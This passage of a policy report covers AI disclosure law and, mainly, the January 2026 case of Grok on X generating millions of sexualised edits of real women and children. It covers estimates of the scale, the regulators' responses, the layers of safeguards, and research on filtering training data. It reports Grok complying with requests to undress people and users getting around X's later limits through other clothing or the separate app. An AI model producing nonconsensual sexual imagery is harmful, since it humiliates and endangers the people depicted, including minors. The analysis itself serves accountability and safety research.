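California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so most of what they now publish would probably exist without the law. The law should have more effect on companies that would have published nothing or might have stopped as competition intensified. SB 53 also gives employees some leverage, because a safety researcher who objects to a rushed release can now tell managers that skipping a promised test would be illegal.

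Whistle-blower protection may be the part of SB 53 most likely to reveal what companies leave out of their disclosures. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these rights cover only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistle-blower law.

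Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding safety information than companies sometimes suggest. A competitor could learn a lot from a description of a model's training data or methods, but much less from knowing how often attacks got past its safeguards. IBM's score of 95 indicates that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose because it is not competing to build the most capable models. Companies can give sensitive information to a regulator or an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

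A harder problem is that most readers cannot do much with the information. Diners in Los Angeles could avoid a restaurant with a bad hygiene grade, but someone who reads that a model might help with a cyberattack cannot protect themselves by choosing a different chatbot, because the danger comes from other people using the model. Large customers and investors have more influence, but they may care more about performance. In California, the office that receives the most sensitive reports deals with emergencies and has no power under SB 53 to delay a release.

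The EU's approach is more promising in this respect, because the AI Office can see the full documents, question the company and order changes. There is evidence that the office questions companies, but none so far that this has made any model safer. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could provide that evidence if the Commission published what each company changed after the first request and which of those changes the company had already planned.

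## Grok's image editing in January 2026: what happens when protections come late

The disclosure laws for frontier developers mainly concern disasters that have not happened, but around New Year 2026 an AI product caused a more ordinary harm on a very large scale. The social network X had let users edit photos with Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, Elon Musk's company xAI. People used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, and X restricted the feature only after Grok had posted millions of images.

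### Nine days on X

X introduced the editing feature in late December 2025. Users could ask Grok's account to alter a photo, and the account posted the result publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

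Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The reporters ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the research group AI Forensics looked at images from the week the surge began.

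| | New York Times | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| Period | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear | People in minimal clothing |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million | No estimate |

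The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Grok made about 4.6 million images in the period, which gives:

4,600,000 × 101 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 23,000

Because of sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and a person's age is often hard to judge from a picture.

The total of three million depends more on which images the CCDH counted than on how it sampled them. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the CCDH did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits. Some users, like Musk, asked for pictures of themselves. Indicator reports that the detection company Copyleaks, which looked only for images made without consent, found roughly one a minute on 31 December in the stream it was watching. The CCDH's estimate works out to an average of 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks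 called its figure conservative, and the surge had only just begun.

Even the lower New York Times estimate is far higher than anything seen before. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

The women in the pictures included actresses, influencers and ordinary X users. One woman told Grok to delete a picture because she had not given permission. According to Indicator, Grok also put a bikini on the body of a woman whom a US immigration agent had just killed. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, write that such images have a "silencing effect" that keeps women out of public life. The three estimates count pictures, so they don't measure how many people were hurt or how badly.

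### What X changed

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, on 14 January X stopped all users worldwide from using the account to put real people into revealing clothing, and Grok would also stop generating such pictures in countries where they were illegal.

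The account then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* said the app reportedly still undressed real people, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse images, found that people had used it to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

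The drop after 8 January suggests that even a crude safeguard can prevent a lot of abuse. But some of the decline may have happened anyway as the trend faded, and some users may have moved to the app, where the pictures are private and researchers cannot count them.

X also benefited from the traffic. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. A company that benefits in this way has a reason to act slowly, which is an argument for requiring protections before launch.

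### The investigations

TechSpot reported that France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were among the countries that investigated Grok. Several countries banned it, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Almost a year later, the main British and EU inquiries into X are still open.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its inquiry on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its restrictions. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that by October, Ofcom had found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X, and X had fixed this. Ofcom had then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. It was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional decision, to which X would have a right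 to reply. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's data protection regulator is also investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reviewed the three yearly risk reports that the law had required X to publish and found that none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is part of X or closely tied to it.

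Britain and the United States now also require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. The EU has no fixed deadline, according to Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*. A deadline helps the person in one picture, but it would have done little to stop the flood. At the average rate in the CCDH's estimate, the number of new sexualised images in 48 hours would have been:

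190 × 60 × 48 ≈ 550,000

### Where X could have built in protection

A company can protect people at several points, from collecting training data to publishing a finished picture.

| Layer | What it can do | What happened with Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out abusive images | A lawsuit accuses xAI of training on child abuse material, which is unproven |
| Model training | Teach the model to refuse | Grok followed simple requests to undress people |
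| Filters | Block a request, or check the picture before anyone sees it | X announced a block on revealing edits of real people on 14 January |
| Default settings | Keep risky features off | People's photos were open to editing without their consent |
| Access | Limit who can use a feature | X restricted it to paying users on 8 January |
| Spread | Keep results private | Grok's account published the pictures itself |

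Filters would probably have helped most. A filter that checks finished pictures can catch a sexualised image however the user worded the request. It also works without retraining the model, so X could have had one in place on the first day.

Public posting distinguished Grok from earlier tools. The head of the CCDH said no earlier tool had had such distribution or been so easy to use. Keeping results private would have reduced the humiliation and given users less reason to copy one another. But it would also have hidden the scale of the problem from everyone except xAI, so private results are safer only if the company checks what its model produces.

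xAI had few people to do such checks. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

Competitors had better but imperfect protection. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann write that most large systems, such as ChatGPT, already had safeguards against these images. However, WIRED reported in December 2025 that in limited tests, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots had also altered photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis. The tests were too small to compare refusal rates with Grok's, but they suggest that the way X published the pictures mattered at least as much as any difference between the models.

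### Voluntary principles

The idea of building in such protections was well established by then. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has promoted three Safety by Design principles since before the first popular chatbots appeared. The first is that the company, not the user, is responsible for safety, so it should look for likely abuse before launch. The second is to give users power over their own safety. The third is transparency and accountability, which includes publishing how well the protections work.

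The second principle is hard to apply to image editing because the person who needs protection is often not the one using the tool. A setting that stopped Grok from altering someone's photos would help only people who knew about it, unless X switched it on for everyone. People without an X account could not use the setting.

In April 2024 the child safety organisation Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human announced more specific commitments for generative AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the first to sign, but xAI was not. The companies promised to:

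- remove child abuse material from training data and report it
- keep images of children apart from adult sexual content in training
- test models for this kind of abuse and release them only after checking
- keep monitoring and improving the protections after release

Thorn has since published progress reports from some signatories, including the model-sharing site Civitai. The reports are evidence of the steps companies took rather than of the results, and they rely largely on self-reporting. Signatories' better behaviour does not show that the commitments worked, because the most careful companies were also the most likely to sign. The larger weakness is that a voluntary commitment does not bind companies that do not sign it.

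### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Someone who downloads a model can remove its filters and refusals, but doing so exposes less if the model never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using text about biological threats instead of images.

Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. To filter the data, software searched for documents containing suspicious terms, and a small classifier then selected which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

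The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted researchers' attempts to restore the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on biological threat text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training often fail within a few dozen steps.

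The protection did not hold when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt, because a filtered model could then use it. A model with a search tool may therefore need other safeguards. The models were also small, and the test questions only approximate the knowledge a real attacker would need.

Rathi and Radford followed this up in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They found that removing individual tokens preserved more useful ability than removing whole documents, and that filtering worked better on larger models. This is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

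Filtering training data is less effective against harmful photo editing. Removing a woman's pictures from the data does not protect her, because the user supplies the photo. Even if a developer removed all sexual images, a model trained on medical pictures and photos of people in swimwear may still be able to produce humiliating images. Data filtering would therefore have been a useful addition to Grok's protections but a poor substitute for checking its output.

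### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban in the same amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out two cases in which a company may not offer a system in the EU:

- The system is intended to produce the prohibited material.
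- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The second case is the important one for a general tool like Grok. Unlike the Act's high-risk tier, the ban takes foreseeable misuse into account, so a company can break the law even if its terms of service prohibit such images. The suggested measures include cleaning training data, refusal training, output filters, usage restrictions and a way for victims to report abuse, which together cover most of the layers in the table above.

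A person or organisation that uses such a system professionally breaks the ban only if they use it to make the prohibited material. Consent must be explicit and specific to the image. Yokota (2026) writes in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* that someone who publishes a holiday photo has not agreed to a sexual version of it. The law firm Cooley points out that the ban also covers systems that were already on the market.

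This EU ban would probably not have stopped much of what Grok did in January. For images of adults, it covers realistic ones that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity. It explicitly excludes partly nude pictures that do neither, so an ordinary bikini picture would be legal under this provision, even if it upset the woman in it. The CCDH included such pictures in its count of three million. Other laws may still apply to them, and a company that uses a cautious filter to block prohibited images may block many bikini edits too.

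The EU requires safeguards to match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the prohibited material, but it set no numerical threshold. The European Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies have to comply before they know exactly what the Commission expects.

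The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities are the main enforcers (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026), but the AI Office supervises AI built into very large platforms (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so it supervises Grok on X.

On the day the ban began, nine of the ten leading websites for such images were still online, according to research described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together the ten had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but repeating the count in a year would be a simple check on enforcement. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such tools off their services. That seems promising, because a small website can move abroad but still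 needs visitors.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or better enforcement of the rules it had. For X, the problem was enforcement, since the DSA already required the company to assess such risks. The ban does close a gap, because the DSA does not cover separate undressing apps (Tech Policy Press, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). But it will help little if investigating the best-known case takes more than a year.

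### What early protection costs

A strict filter can block legitimate uses. Doctors work with images of naked bodies, artists make nudes, and shops let customers try on swimwear virtually. The EU exempted such uses when the person consents or the image exposes nothing intimate. It also made an exception for patients who cannot consent. But a filter cannot easily check consent, so a cautious company may block all of these uses.

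The Grok figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a filter had stopped 99% of the three million sexualised images in the CCDH's estimate but had also wrongly blocked 1% of the other 1.6 million:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Sexualised images stopped | 2,970,000 |
| Sexualised images still posted | 30,000 |
| Harmless images blocked | 16,000 |

The percentages are invented, but even a filter with many more false alarms would be worth using. People can make a wrongly blocked edit in another program, but a victim cannot undo the spread of a fake nude. X would still need a quick way for people to report abuse, because 30,000 images would remain.

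The ban could burden developers of open-source models more heavily, because they cannot monitor users or repair a copy after someone downloads it. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann support the ban but argue that a developer with reasonable safeguards should not be liable when someone else removes them. The EU partly accepted this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable for the way a model is released. This is fair to careful developers but leaves victims with little protection from altered copies. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to also cover the misuse of open models.

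Companies also cannot foresee every kind of misuse. AI Forensics found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among Grok's images, which a nudity filter would have missed. But the use of Grok to undress people was foreseeable, since the first well-known app for it had appeared in 2019 and xAI had launched a "spicy" mode for sexual content in August 2025.

X could also have found the problem cheaply by releasing the feature to a small group first and looking at the results. In the week that AI Forensics studied, 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing. If a trial had produced a similar share, the chance that ten randomly chosen pictures would include none of them is:

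(1 − 0.53)^10 ≈ 0.0005

That is about one in 2,000, so one employee could have noticed the problem in a few minutes.
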